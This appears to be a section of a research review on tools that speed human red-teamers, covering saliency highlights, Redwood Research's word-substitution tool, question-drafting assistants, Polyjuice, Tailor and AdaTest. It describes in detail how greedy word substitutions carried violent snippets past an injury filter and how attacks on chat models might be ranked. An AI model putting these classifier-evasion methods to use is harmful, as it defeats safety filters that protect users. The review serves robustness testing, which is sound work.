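Some experiments on saliency itself are more favourable. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, found that saliency maps helped people catch an image classifier's errors better than example images did. For text, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier study in which people improved an email classifier after seeing how much each word mattered. These results suggest that people can learn something about a model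 from highlights, but they do not show that people can use what they learn to write inputs that make the model fail. The email classifier was also far simpler than a modern language model.

Newer work on language models hasn't supplied the missing comparison. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents an explanation tool, but its user study collected only subjective ratings. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a more demanding exercise, in which teams of researchers had to work out what hidden goal a model had been trained to pursue. Such exercises make poor controlled trials because, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains, people can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, they vary in skill, and there are few experts to recruit. Highlighting is easier to test because crowdworkers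 can attack a new text each time. The Redwood tool was an obvious candidate for such a test, but it combined highlighting with word substitutions, and Ziegler and colleagues didn't measure their effects separately.

### How highlights can mislead

Highlights can lead an adversary to change the wrong word. In one Quizbowl session, a writer repeatedly replaced highlighted words in a question about the politician Huey Long, but the neural network kept answering correctly. The writer gave up and submitted a fairly ordinary question. Each score describes the current draft, so once a word is replaced, the model may rely on others that scored low before. Even accurate highlights can be hard to act on. In the test with ten-word headlines, masking "to" cut OLMo's right-leaning articles from 8 in 10 to 1 in 10, which gives an adversary little idea of what to write next. People may also misread the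 colours. Mozes and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate the highlighting on strongly emotional words.

The more serious worry is that adversaries will edit only the coloured words. A display can't mark a word that isn't there, so it draws attention away from tactics that add material or restructure the passage. The Quizbowl writers don't seem to have limited themselves to the coloured words. In a sample of 100 of their questions, 26% used clues that weren't in the models' training data and 25% required several steps of reasoning. The order in which the film reviewers replaced words also suggests that they didn't simply follow the colours. But the Quizbowl writers were experts with plenty of time, and without a comparison group nobody knows whether they would have used a wider range of tactics with no highlights.

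Developers could test both risks by randomly assigning people to see no highlights, real highlights, or the same colours shuffled among the words. If shuffled colours work as well as real ones, the benefit comes from prompting people to keep editing and the scores add nothing. Developers could also compare the share of edits that fall on coloured words with the share that fall on the same words when the colours are hidden, which would show how strongly the display steers people.

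## Suggesting word substitutions

Highlighting shows an adversary where to edit, but the adversary still has to think of a replacement. Redwood's tool also suggests replacements. Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors with and without the tool, and their figures imply that it made the contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Redwood has also given estimates of twofold, tenfold and thousandfold speedups, each from a different comparison.

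### How the tool works

The contractor starts with a snippet in which somebody gets hurt and which the filter correctly rejects. The page shows the text in editable boxes, along with its current score and the score the contractor needs to get below. Underneath, the same text is divided into tokens, with the most salient ones in yellow. Clicking a token opens a menu of replacements, and clicking between two tokens opens a menu of words to insert.

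Two models produce each menu. A masked language model, trained to predict words hidden in ordinary text, lists words that could plausibly fill a blank at the place the contractor clicked. The injury filter, a model with 304 million parameters, then scores the snippet once with each candidate in place, and the software puts the lowest-scoring candidates at the top. Without the masked model, the words that lower the score most might make no sense in the sentence. However, the masked model has no information about what the sentence is supposed to mean.

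The contractor supplies that part. Let x be the snippet, f the filter's score, and x[i→c] the snippet with the word c in position i. At each step the contractor looks for:

the c with the lowest f(x[i→c]), provided that x[i→c] still describes an injury

The software calculates f, and the contractor judges the condition after the comma.

This procedure is a greedy search, which takes the largest immediate gain at each step without planning ahead. Greedy searches take little compute. If the menu held 50 words for each position in a 60-token snippet, the filter could score every one-word replacement in 3,000 runs, while trying every combination would take 50⁶⁰ runs. But the best first step can lead to a dead end.

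Suppose the invented filter from the previous section gives "The nurse bandaged his swollen hand" a score of 0.90, and the adversary clicks on "bandaged". The menu lists "held" first, with a score of 0.50, and "wrapped" second, with 0.68. The greedy choice is "held", which leaves only "swollen" to indicate an injury. Replacing "swollen" with "warm" would remove the injury, and replacing it with "purple" would leave a hand that might just be cold, so the adversary is stuck at 0.50. After choosing "wrapped", the adversary could replace "swollen" with "purple", which might lower the score to 0.20, because a nurse who wraps a purple hand is presumably treating an injury. A person can see the problem with "held" and go back to choose "wrapped", or rewrite the whole sentence.

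The starting snippet also helps contractors. In Redwood's first round, they had to invent a whole scene. Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's adversarial training team, said in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022) that giving them an existing violent scene reduced the creativity they needed.

### An attack from start to finish

Ziegler and colleagues published selected steps from one session with the tool. The target was a version of the filter that Redwood had retrained on 1,492 examples from the first round.

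| Time | Score | What the adversary had just done |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | 0.67 | Opened the starting snippet |
| 3:35 | 0.27 | Accepted suggestions near the beginning and adjusted the text to fit them |
| 3:42 | 0.066 | Accepted many suggestions throughout |
| 3:42 | 0.11 | Typed a new clause |
| 3:46 | 0.0059 | Accepted many replacements and insertions near the end |
| 3:46 | 0.072 | Rewrote the ending by hand |
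| 3:48 | 0.0034 | Accepted more suggestions near the end |
| 3:49 | 0.0026 | Corrected a phrase by hand |
| 3:50 | 0.002 | Lengthened the last sentence, by hand and with suggestions |

In the starting snippet, a character with binoculars thinks there may be a survivor in some rubble, and the last sentence mentions over a hundred bodies in one building. The suggestions changed the binoculars to a rifle and the rubble to overgrowth. The adversary then added that the search would be worth it if they found even one survivor. This raised the score from 0.066 to 0.11, but it also gave the tool a new clause to work on, and within four minutes further suggestions lowered the score to 0.0059. The next manual edit, saying that the survivor had lived through the attack, raised the score twelvefold. Suggested replacements then changed the attack to a smuggling trip to the border, and the score fell to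 0.0034.

Two of the adversary's manual edits raised the score, and an automatic greedy search would have rejected both. The adversary accepted these temporary increases, and each time the score later fell below where it had been before the edit. Suggested word substitutions produced almost all of the reduction, while the adversary kept the text intelligible and added new material. The last manual correction also lowered the score slightly.

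The time the adversary needed in this session also depended on the limit. Under the limit of 0.05 that Redwood used when collecting training data, the adversary could have submitted the snippet at 3:46, after 19 minutes. In its timed evaluation, Redwood used a limit of about 0.0021 for this version of the filter, and the snippet only got below that at 3:50.

A series of small substitutions can change a snippet's meaning even if each one looks minor. At one point, "lifeless" bodies became "mummified" and "rotting". They were still dead, but the new words suggest that they died long ago, which makes it less obvious that the sentence reveals a new injury. An adversary who checks only the latest word may miss this change, so validators need to read the finished snippet without seeing the edits behind it.

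### Times with and without the tool

Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took to break two versions of the filter, the original and one adversarially trained on all the examples Redwood had collected.

| Target model | Adversaries | Minutes per break (95% interval) | Breaks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | Unaided | 20 (16 to 24) | 3.0 |
| Original filter | Assisted | 13 (12 to 14) | 4.6 |
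| Retrained filter | Unaided | 44 (31 to 67) | 1.4 |
| Retrained filter | Assisted | 26 (24 to 29) | 2.3 |

The tool made contractors 1.5 times as fast against the original filter and 1.7 times as fast against the retrained one. If we treat the conditions as independent, the intervals in the table imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 1.9 and 1.1 to 2.5, respectively. Both ranges lie above 1, so the tool probably helped. They overlap almost completely, so there is no good evidence that the tool helps more as the model becomes harder to break.

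The baseline was strong because people attacking by hand also saw the filter's exact score. The experiment therefore measured what the tool adds to a live score. Adversaries who saw only "accepted" or "rejected" might have gained much more from the tool.

The contractors weren't novices either. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of them, says it chose patient people with creative writing experience and some understanding of machine learning. It says euphemisms, simple abstractions and double negatives all failed against the filter, and its team needed special tools to get past it. Surge AI was advertising its own service, but its account suggests that the contractors were capable and had already used up the obvious ideas, so the gain for beginners could be quite different.

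Every adversary had the tool in the main evaluation, which compared four versions of the filter. Two other contractors labelled each rewrite, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed an injury in 84% of the 1,584 snippets, or about 1,330 breaks.

That share is probably too high. Because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, labellers could answer only "Yes" or "No", and Ziegler and colleagues report that they labelled many borderline snippets "Yes". Labellers of the earlier training data could also choose "Unsure", and they marked 62% of assisted rewrites as injuries overall and about 70% by the end of collection. Stricter labels would lengthen all the times in the table. They would change the estimated gain only if assisted and unaided adversaries produced different proportions of borderline snippets, which Ziegler and colleagues don't report.

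### Whether the two conditions matched

The unaided times come from a smaller experiment, which Ziegler and colleagues describe as a comparison of attacks with and without the tool. But the assisted times of 13 and 26 minutes match those from the main evaluation, and Redwood had announced them before it published any unaided times. The researchers therefore probably reused the earlier assisted results and collected only the unaided ones afterwards.

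The widths of the intervals also support this. If breaks occur independently, an interval of 31 to 67 minutes corresponds to about 25 breaks, and one of 16 to 24 minutes to about 90. The assisted intervals are so narrow that each must be based on several hundred breaks, about as many as the main evaluation would have produced.

If the researchers did reuse those results, the comparison has some of the weaknesses of a study without random assignment. Contractors who had used the tool for weeks would have applied what they learned from it to the unaided task, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. If different and less experienced people did the unaided work, the tool would look more useful than it is. Ziegler and colleagues don't say how many contractors worked unaided, how they assigned them, or whether they used the same pass mark.

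They also don't say whether the unaided contractors started with a violent snippet or a blank page. An earlier version of their paper lists the starting snippets as one of three forms of help, along with the substitution menu and the highlighting. If the unaided contractors had to invent their own scenes, some of the measured gain came from the snippets, which any developer could provide without building a tool.

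The published intervals cover only some of this uncertainty. For the main evaluation, the researchers calculated them by resampling attempts instead of people. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to about 2.5.

### Why estimates of the speed-up range from 1.5 to 1,000

The largest estimate of the tool's benefit compares it with random sampling, so it mostly reflects the value of searching deliberately. Redwood estimated that finding one failure of the original filter by chance would require labelling 30,000 story snippets and cost about $10,000. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes, at a cost of about $8, which made the search about 1,250 times cheaper.

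The figure of a thousand is rough even as a comparison with random sampling. It depends on an estimate, based on only two missed injuries, that 0.003% of the filtered output contained an injury. The 95% interval runs from zero to 0.007%. At the upper end, the tool would be about 600 times more efficient than random sampling, and at the lower end there would be no failures for random sampling to find.

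The tenfold estimate comes from an informal experiment with a single contractor, which Ziegler and colleagues described in the earlier version of their paper. The contractor attacked an intermediate version of the filter, which Redwood had trained on handwritten attacks and paraphrases of them. The contractor could spend up to 30 minutes on each snippet and could skip unpromising ones. With the substitution tool, the contractor submitted a snippet every 7 minutes and broke the filter every 20 minutes. Without it, the contractor broke the filter once in three and a half hours.

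A single break in three and a half hours is very little evidence of how long someone normally needs to find one, which could be anything from about 40 minutes to more than 100 hours. The true gain could have been as small as twofold, so the experiment doesn't contradict the later and better one. The final version of the paper omits the tenfold figure and gives the contractors' times instead.

Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, later gave the twofold estimate, stating that the tools had made contractors twice as fast at finding weak examples. This seems to be a generous rounding of the same results. He also expressed regret that Redwood's original announcement had given too positive an impression of the project as a whole.

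| Estimated gain | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 times | Labelling random snippets | Estimated costs, with two observed failures behind the random rate |
| About 10 times | One contractor without the substitution tool | A single unaided break in 3.5 hours |
| 2 times | Unaided contractors | A rounded statement in the later post |
| 1.5 to 1.7 times | Unaided contractors | Times from the final paper |

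The last row gives a rough idea of how much work the tool saved. Redwood collected 4,904 assisted rewrites for training, and labellers confirmed an injury in about 3,000 of them. Saving 7 minutes per break, as with the original filter, would come to about 350 hours of work, or $13,000 at the rate of pay above. Saving 18 minutes, as with the retrained filter, would come to about 900 hours, or $34,000. A project that needs only 100 breaks would save 12 to 30 hours, which is unlikely to cover the cost of building the software. A ready-made tool would still be worth using, because it takes much less time to set up.

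### Blatant failures

Most of the contractors' breaks were indirect or borderline. Ziegler, posting as dmz, guessed that the tool would speed people up much more if they were looking for blatant failures, but Redwood didn't test this. The main evidence is one example by Nate Thomas of Redwood, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The retrained filter gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass. Thomas spent about 40 minutes on it, going over part of the text several times and replacing many words with the highest-ranked suggestions.

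The tool might matter more in such a case because people have little sense of which words will hide an explicit death from the filter. The surrounding words have to outweigh the obvious ones, and in Thomas's example they form a list of patrol boats and night-time spying that has nothing to do with the death. Few people would think of that unaided, but repeated greedy substitution can find it without anybody understanding why it works. A borderline injury, by contrast, needs only a vague sentence, which a good writer can produce alone.

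Redwood's researchers guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear-cut failure in the final filter. If so, 40 minutes would be at least four or five times faster. But the researchers had not tried an unaided search, and Thomas knew the project far better than a contractor would. The example was also picked for publication, so it is weak evidence of how long the average attempt takes.

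A proper test would count only breaks above a set level of severity. Redwood already had a suitable scale. One researcher used it to rate ten snippets per filter from 1 to 10 for severity and clarity, without knowing which filter each snippet had fooled. Several raters could apply the scale to every break from both groups. If unaided adversaries need several hours for each blatant failure, the unaided group would need perhaps 100 hours to find 25. That is slow, but the average gain would greatly understate the value of a tool that helps modestly with weak failures and a lot with severe ones.

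### Which part of the tool helps

Redwood never tested the menu and the highlighting separately, so the gain of 1.5 to 1.7 times reflects their combined effect, possibly along with that of the starting snippets. In the published session, most of the large drops followed suggested replacements, which is some evidence that the menu contributed to the gain. But the session can't show how quickly the same person would have found those words without suggestions.

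The menu suggests words that fit the context and ranks them by their effect on the filter. Researchers could isolate the effect of the ranking by giving one group the usual menu and another group the same words in alphabetical order, with the live score visible to both. If the groups performed equally well, the ranking would be unnecessary and the tool would be much easier to adapt to other models. A third group could have the ranked menu without highlighting.

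Such a test needs many breaks, because the difference between two versions of a tool is likely to be smaller than the difference between having a tool and having none. Detecting a 1.3-fold difference with 80% probability would take about 230 breaks in each group if breaks were independent. At four breaks an hour, that is nearly 60 hours of work per group. Redwood's main evaluation yielded about 1,330 breaks, so a project of the same size could collect enough.

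### When the target returns only text

When the target is a chat model, the masked language model can still suggest words for an adversary's message, because it doesn't need access to the target. Ranking the suggestions becomes difficult, however, because a chat model produces a reply rather than a numeric score like the injury filter's.

In a comment on the post by dmz, Quintin Pope described this problem for a language model that reasons in writing before deciding whether a text contains violence. Such a model gives a yes-or-no verdict instead of a score that the tool can use. Pope proposed running the model repeatedly and using the fraction of runs in which it reported violence as the score. The same method works for a chat model if a person or program judges whether each reply is a failure.

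Comparing words by counting failed replies is slow. If one candidate word makes a chat model fail 5% of the time and another 10%, telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 220 replies per word. Ranking a menu of 20 words this way would take about 4,400 replies, each of which must be judged, while Redwood's filter would need 20 runs.

A count is also useless when the adversary is far from success, because if the model refuses every time with every candidate word, they all tie at zero. Redwood's adversary could see the score fall from 0.67 to 0.27 and then to 0.066 while the filter was still rejecting the text. If the tool had shown only the verdict, using the stricter pass mark, the adversary would have seen "rejected" until the final minute.

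A developer attacking its own model has better options. Sam Marks, replying to Pope, suggested training a classifier that reads the model's written reasoning along with the text and returns a score, which would make gradients available again. A developer could also use the model's internal probabilities to rank words by how likely they make a particular harmful reply. An outsider could calculate the ranking on an open model and hope that it also holds for the target model.

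A ranking borrowed from another model may not carry over well, because these attacks are closely tailored to one model. Pope gave Thomas's example to GPT-3, which also missed the violence when asked directly but usually found it when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that it was unsurprising for a different model to get the example right, and that the useful question was how easily people could break that model with the same tools. A borrowed ranking could still save time as a source of ideas, but an adversary would have to test each idea on the target model.

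The adversary's task also changes with a chat model, because failure is judged by whether the reply is harmful. The adversary can therefore change a message completely, whereas with the injury filter they had to preserve the text's meaning because the text itself was the evidence of failure. This freedom makes it less useful to restrict edits to one word at a time, and software that drafts or rewrites whole messages is a more natural form of help.

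## Drafting whole examples for the adversary

Bartolo and colleagues ran the best-measured test of a generative annotation assistant. Workers trying to beat a question-answering model succeeded 5.4 times an hour in the most productive assisted setting, compared with 0.7 times unaided. Redwood's word-level tool achieved a gain of 1.5 to 1.7 times, compared with sevenfold here, but the unaided workers in the two experiments had very different reasons to keep trying.

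### How the assistant chooses a draft

Once the worker has highlighted an answer in a passage, the assistant drafts a question for it, and the worker may have found a break if the target model answers the final version differently. The assistant can write many questions for one answer, so the software needs a rule for choosing which to show. Bartolo and colleagues tried three. If p is the passage, a the highlighted answer and q a draft question, the rules are:

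- likelihood: show the q with the highest P(q | p, a), the probability that the assistant assigns to the question
- failure: prefer a q that the target answers with something other than a
- uncertainty: prefer the q on which the target is least confident in its own answer

Suppose a passage reads, "Work on the bridge began in 1923. It opened in 1932, and the ferry closed five years later." The worker highlights "1932", and the assistant writes four drafts.

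| Draft question | Probability under the assistant | Target's answer | Target's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | 0.30 | 1932 | 0.97 |
| When was the bridge built? | 0.20 | 1923 | 0.70 |
| In what year did people stop needing the ferry? | 0.05 | 1932 | 0.41 |
| When did the ferry first face competition from the bridge? | 0.02 | 1923 | 0.80 |

Ranking by likelihood puts the question about the opening first. It is a good question, but the target answers it easily, so the draft only saves the worker some typing. Ranking by uncertainty favours the question about needing the ferry, which is ambiguous because people might have stopped needing the ferry when the bridge opened or when the ferry closed. The target's low confidence may reflect that ambiguity.

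Ranking by failure could bring up either of the two questions that the target answers with "1923". The question about competition exposes a real failure, because a bridge can't compete with a ferry until it opens. The question about when the bridge was built is doubtful, because a validator might accept 1923. The software can't distinguish them, so the worker has to reject or repair the doubtful question. A repaired version may be clear enough for the target to answer correctly.

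Question answering suits failure ranking unusually well because the assistant writes each question for a known answer, so the software only has to compare the target's answer with the highlighted words. Drafts for a story filter or a chatbot have no known answer, so ranking them by failure would require a second model as judge, with the problems Redwood's researchers ran into. Ranking by likelihood requires nothing from the target, but ranking by uncertainty requires a confidence score, which an adversary who sees only text would have to estimate from repeated runs.

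In some settings the software suggested the answer as well as the question, so the worker did not have to search the passage for a promising detail. The software therefore also determined which part of the passage to attack, which affects the variety of failures found.

### Results from twenty settings

Bartolo and colleagues collected 2,000 validated examples in each of twenty settings, or 40,000 in total. Workers wrote ordinary questions in some settings and adversarial ones in others. The researchers assigned workers to settings at random, which makes this a much stronger test than Redwood's. They also paid bonuses for breaking the model and had three validators check each question.

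The three adversarial settings below show how differently an assistant can affect writing speed and the rate of breaks.

| Setting | Seconds per question | Seconds per break | Breaks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 61.5 | 4,863 | 0.7 |
| Drafts ranked by failure, no suggested answers | 63.9 | 1,262 | 2.9 |
| Most productive assisted setting | 44.2 | 668 | 5.4 |

Failure-ranked drafts without suggested answers slowed people down slightly but cut the time per break by 74%, entirely because a larger share of the questions were breaks. A developer who measured only writing time would have concluded that this version of the assistant was useless. The slower pace is not surprising, because a worker has to read a difficult draft, check whether the highlighted answer is correct, and perhaps rewrite it, while an unaided worker can quickly write an easy question.

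In the most productive setting, workers wrote faster and the validated model error rate rose from 1.86% to 9.46%. As with unaided work, the reported time per break is longer than the time per question divided by the error rate, but by either measure workers found breaks about seven times as fast.

The experiment's headline figures, a 37% speed-up and a fivefold increase in the rate of fooling the model, come from different settings. The setting with the fivefold increase reduced the time per question by 28%. Treating the 37% as a cut in time and combining it with the fivefold increase would give about eight times as many model-fooling questions an hour, more than in any setting.

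Even the sevenfold figure is less certain than it looks. If the error rates apply to the 2,000 examples in each setting, unaided workers found only about 37 model failures, compared with about 189 in the most productive setting. Because these counts are small, the 95% interval for the fivefold increase in the error rate is roughly 3.6 to 7.2, even on the generous assumption that failures are independent. If the unaided count was low by chance, the gain in every assisted setting is exaggerated, since they all share that baseline. The best result among many settings is also usually inflated by chance.

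Unaided workers also had little reason to persevere, because even easy questions earned the basic payment, while Redwood's contractors had to keep rewriting until the filter's score fell below the limit. If Bartolo and colleagues had paid only for successful questions, unaided workers would probably have tried harder and the assistant's advantage would have been smaller. But that advantage would have to shrink a great deal to be as small as the one in Redwood's study.

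At the reported times, collecting 100 breaks would take 135 hours of writing without assistance, 35 hours with failure-ranked drafts alone, and 19 hours in the most productive setting. Assistance also reduces validation work. With three validators on every question, each break requires about 161 checks without assistance and about 32 in the most productive setting. A team that wanted only breaks could reduce both numbers of checks by sending validators just the questions that the target got wrong.

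These rates count only confirmed failures, so ambiguous drafts can't have inflated them unless the validators were too lenient. But the rates don't measure how much the workers contributed. A worker adds to the search by turning a failure-ranked draft into a harder question, but acts as another validator when accepting the draft unchanged. Developers can record how many confirmed failures came from unedited drafts, and if nearly all did, they could try sending the drafts straight to validators.

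### Tools that rewrite existing examples

Other drafting tools start from an existing example and write close variants of it. They help build contrast sets, which pair each test example with a similar one whose correct answer is different. For instance, a sentiment classifier may correctly label "It is great for kids" as positive but also label "It is great for no one" as positive.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained the small language model GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences to build *Polyjuice*, which writes variants of a sentence. The user can supply only the sentence, or can also choose one of eight kinds of change, such as adding a negation or altering a quantity, or mark where the change should go. A filter removes variants to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. Crowdworkers judged that a native speaker had probably written 76% to 86% of the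 remaining variants, depending on the task.

Polyjuice doesn't check whether a change alters the correct answer. *AutoCAD* (2022) describes it as an untargeted generator for this reason, and notes that people still have to label its output. Wu and colleagues showed crowdworkers an original example, its label and three variants, and asked them to label each variant or reject it as badly written. Workers took a median of 10 seconds per variant. After the researchers removed unreliable workers and badly written variants, the labeling time came to about 36 seconds for each variant they kept.

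Wu and colleagues compared this with the average of about two minutes that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton reported in 2020 for writing a variant by hand, and estimated the time saving at around 70%. The two figures come from separate projects with different workers and instructions. The two-minute figure also excludes quality checks, which would make handwritten variants take longer and increase the saving.

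The time saving is smaller for contrast sets, which need variants with a different correct label. Depending on the task, between 40% and 63% of the variants kept the original label. At 36 seconds per variant, a usable contrast example would therefore take 60 to 97 seconds. That is about 20% to 50% less than the two minutes it takes to write one by hand, before allowing for the missing quality checks. The 70% figure is fairer for training data, where variants that keep their label are also useful.

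The variants exposed failures even though the software hadn't selected them for fooling the target. A model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was 91.6% accurate on the original examples and 72.3% on the contrast set. At the labelling pace above, that would be roughly 10 to 17 apparent failures an hour. This is a higher rate than Bartolo and colleagues found in any setting, but it is weak evidence about which tools are better, because their target had already trained on adversarial questions and they counted only failures that several validators had confirmed.

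Wu and colleagues also tried choosing surprising variants. They used SHAP, which scores each word's importance, to estimate how much a change should affect the target's answer. They then picked variants where the estimate was badly wrong, such as a change to a low-scoring word that reversed the answer. In a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates, replacing "friend" with "woman" in a question about helping a friend with depression reversed the answer, although "friend" had a low score.

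Polyjuice tested its choice of surprising variants on 13 graduate students with experience in explaining models. Each student saw an example with its importance scores, tried about six edits while watching the model's answers, and then predicted its answers to six new variants. The students got 45% of the surprising variants wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Two other graduate students tried to write equally surprising variants by hand, which took them 1.5 to 2 hours for 20 examples. An independent rater found 85% of the handwritten variants natural, compared with 95% of those from Polyjuice.

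In 84% of the variants that participants in the same study wrote themselves, they changed words with importance scores in the top 15%. This is some evidence that the scores steer people's edits, but no group worked without them, so, as with the film reviewers, the display may not be the cause. The surprising variants show what people can miss when they focus on high-scoring words. A tool that drafts edits to low-scoring words could be a useful addition to a saliency display.

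An adversary can also use a set of drafted variants to turn one odd result into a tactic. Wu and colleagues added negations to 895 examples that their target model had correctly labelled as neutral, meaning the second sentence might or might not be true given the first. Adding "not" changed the model's answer to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, and replacing a word like "the" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Some of those new answers were correct, so these aren't failure rates. But an adversary can use them to decide where to look next, which would be hard to do from a few handwritten attempts.

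### Drafts that follow an expert's instructions

Polyjuice leaves the exact change largely to the language model. *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the user finer control. The software first marks who did what to whom in a sentence, and when, where or why. The user changes one of those parts, and a language model writes the new sentence. For example, if the user swaps the two people in "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the model writes a sentence in which the athlete comforts the doctor.

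An expert can write such an instruction once and apply it to a whole dataset. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, one instruction replaced a person in the question with another person from the passage. A question asking whether the comic-book character Deadpool has a child became one asking whether his bride does, and the correct answer changed from yes to no. Ordinary models tend to ignore instructions that would produce an unlikely sentence. Ross and colleagues therefore also trained their model on 541,000 examples of text that didn't match the instructions, penalising it for producing that text.

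Two of the researchers checked drafts for 100 original examples in each of four tasks. They counted an example as a success if at least one draft changed the correct answer and needed no more than minor fixes.

| Task | Drafts inspected per example | Examples with a usable draft |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 1 | 82% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 1 | 81% |
| Putting events in order | 1 | 71% |
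| Analysing the grammar of a sentence | up to 10 | 65% |

The grammar task was harder because the software had to write new text instead of rearranging existing text. It produced a usable draft for 82% of examples when the original phrase described a noun and the new version had to attach it to the verb, but for only 48% when the change went the other way.

Ross and colleagues argue that the software saves labour, but they didn't time anyone using it. The saving is most plausible for grammar, where Gardner and colleagues reported in 2020 that experts needed 10 to 15 minutes to write each variant. Even if an expert spent five minutes reading each set of ten drafts, and 65% of the sets contained a usable variant, each usable variant would take under eight minutes. Someone also has to write and debug the instruction, so the software saves time overall only if the team applies that instruction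 to many examples.

The resulting variants were about as hard as handwritten ones. A question-answering model with 83% accuracy on the ordinary test scored 65% on both the drafted set and the experts' set. Ross and colleagues warn against relying on that measure, because anyone can lower a model's accuracy by generating many examples of one known error. They also compared vocabulary in the grammar task. In one direction, 78% of the new words in the drafts were distinct, compared with 99% in the experts' edits; in the other, both reached 100%. Fewer than 15% of the distinct words appeared in both sets, so the drafts at least added words that the experts hadn't used. However, differently worded sentences can all exploit the same weakness.

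### When a draft saves no time

Giving people text to edit doesn't always make them faster. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) asked professional annotators to read a text from Wikipedia and write sentences about it. Most versions of the task asked for three sentences: one that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. The basic version had empty boxes. Another filled each box with a copy of the text, and a third filled it with a similar sentence from elsewhere in Wikipedia. The researchers expected annotators to work faster with less to type.

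Annotators took three to four minutes per text in all five versions the researchers tried, including the two with pre-filled boxes. Many of the 19 annotators worked on several versions in turn, and the researchers note that this put the basic version at a slight disadvantage because annotators had received less feedback when they used it. Even with this advantage over the basic version, the pre-filled boxes did not save time.

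The software filled the boxes with existing sentences rather than writing new ones to fit the required answer, and nobody was trying to fool a model, so this wasn't a test of a generative assistant. An annotator who receives a copy of the original sentence still has to think of a change that makes it false. Typing seems to be a small part of the work, which fits the finding that failure-ranked drafts didn't speed up question writers either. A draft saves thinking only if it solves a difficult part of the problem, such as finding a question that the target model gets wrong.

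Pre-filled text made labels harder to guess from the annotators' sentences alone. In the basic version, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in sentences that had to be false, so a model could often guess the label from that word. A model that saw only the annotators' sentences guessed 57.9% of labels correctly for the basic version and 40.4% when the boxes had started with copies of the original. Random guessing would get about 33%. But the pre-filled versions produced worse training data for other tasks.

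The comparison in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* was stricter in one respect, because every method got the same amount of annotator time. In two methods, software created the sentence pairs and people only labelled them, while in the third, people wrote the examples. The researchers collected more than 3,000 examples with each method, and neither software-led method produced better training data than the examples people wrote. Labelling drafts may be quick, as the Polyjuice figures suggest, but a larger set of labelled drafts isn't necessarily more useful.

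A better generator may change this result. Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?*, cite a later project in which the language model GPT-3 generated entailment examples and people evaluated them. The project produced more effective models, but it tested the examples as training data and did not measure how quickly adversaries find failures.

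### Drafting with current language models

The best-measured assistants date from 2021, and some of their faults should matter less now. A current language model can write a fluent variant of almost any sentence, follow detailed instructions without special training, and check whether its own question has more than one reasonable answer. Workers would spend less time discarding nonsense, but they might also check less carefully, because a fluent draft with a subtle error is harder to reject than an ungrammatical one. Wu and colleagues already worried in 2021 that users would accept drafts hastily.

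Failure ranking, however, becomes less useful as target models improve, because it works only if some of the drafts fool the target. If one draft in 20 does, a batch of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one, but if one in 1,000 does, the chance falls to 5%. The software can generate larger batches, but it has to run the target on every draft, and a larger share of the apparent failures will come from mistakes in the questions, which don't become rarer as the target improves.

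The closest test with a recent model is the shopping-assistant study by Park and colleagues, where students with software aids succeeded about 3.5 times as often as without them. The students received several aids at once, including proposals for whole messages, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of drafting. It also can't be meaningfully compared with the fivefold improvement in question answering, because the tasks and the ways of counting success differ too much.

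Repeating the 2021 experiment with a current assistant would be fairly cheap. One group could write unaided, another could see drafts ranked by likelihood, and a third could see drafts ranked by failure. To find out what the adversary adds, the researchers could also send unedited failure-ranked drafts directly to validators. If unaided workers again needed 4,863 seconds per break, detecting a doubling with 80% probability would take about 25 unaided breaks, or 34 hours of work in each group. A target that people rarely beat would require far more hours, and paying the unaided group would then be the main expense.

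## Working with a language model that proposes attacks

Unlike the drafting tools described so far, some tools build on earlier successes. They show a language model the failures a person has already accepted and ask for more like them. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced one such tool, AdaTest. In the paper's user studies, experts found failures about five times as fast with it, and people without technical training about ten times as fast. Researchers who have since tested similar tools with newer models have learned more about how people use suggestions than about how much time the suggestions save.

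### The loop in AdaTest

A test in AdaTest pairs an input with an expectation, such as a sentence that a sentiment classifier should not label negative. The person starts a topic, a folder of related tests, with a few tests that the target model may well pass. The software copies some of them, seven by default, into a prompt, and a language model continues the list. Ribeiro and Lundberg used GPT-3. The software typically collects 25 to 150 new tests, runs the target on them all, and sorts them by a failure score, such as the probability that the target assigns to the wrong label. The person reads only the top few, accepts the valid ones, and files them under topics.

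The software then builds the next prompt from the accepted tests. It favours tests with high failure scores and tends to put them near the end, where they have more influence on what the language model writes. The person can therefore steer the search by accepting and filing tests, without describing what to look for. If a new topic is empty, the software uses tests from neighbouring topics and labels each with its topic, so the new topic's name can be enough to produce relevant proposals.

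Ribeiro and Lundberg illustrate two rounds with Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier, which labels text positive, neutral or negative. The person starts with plain statements of identity, such as "I am an Asian man", which the classifier should not label negative. An older set of tests had found no failures of this kind in commercial models.

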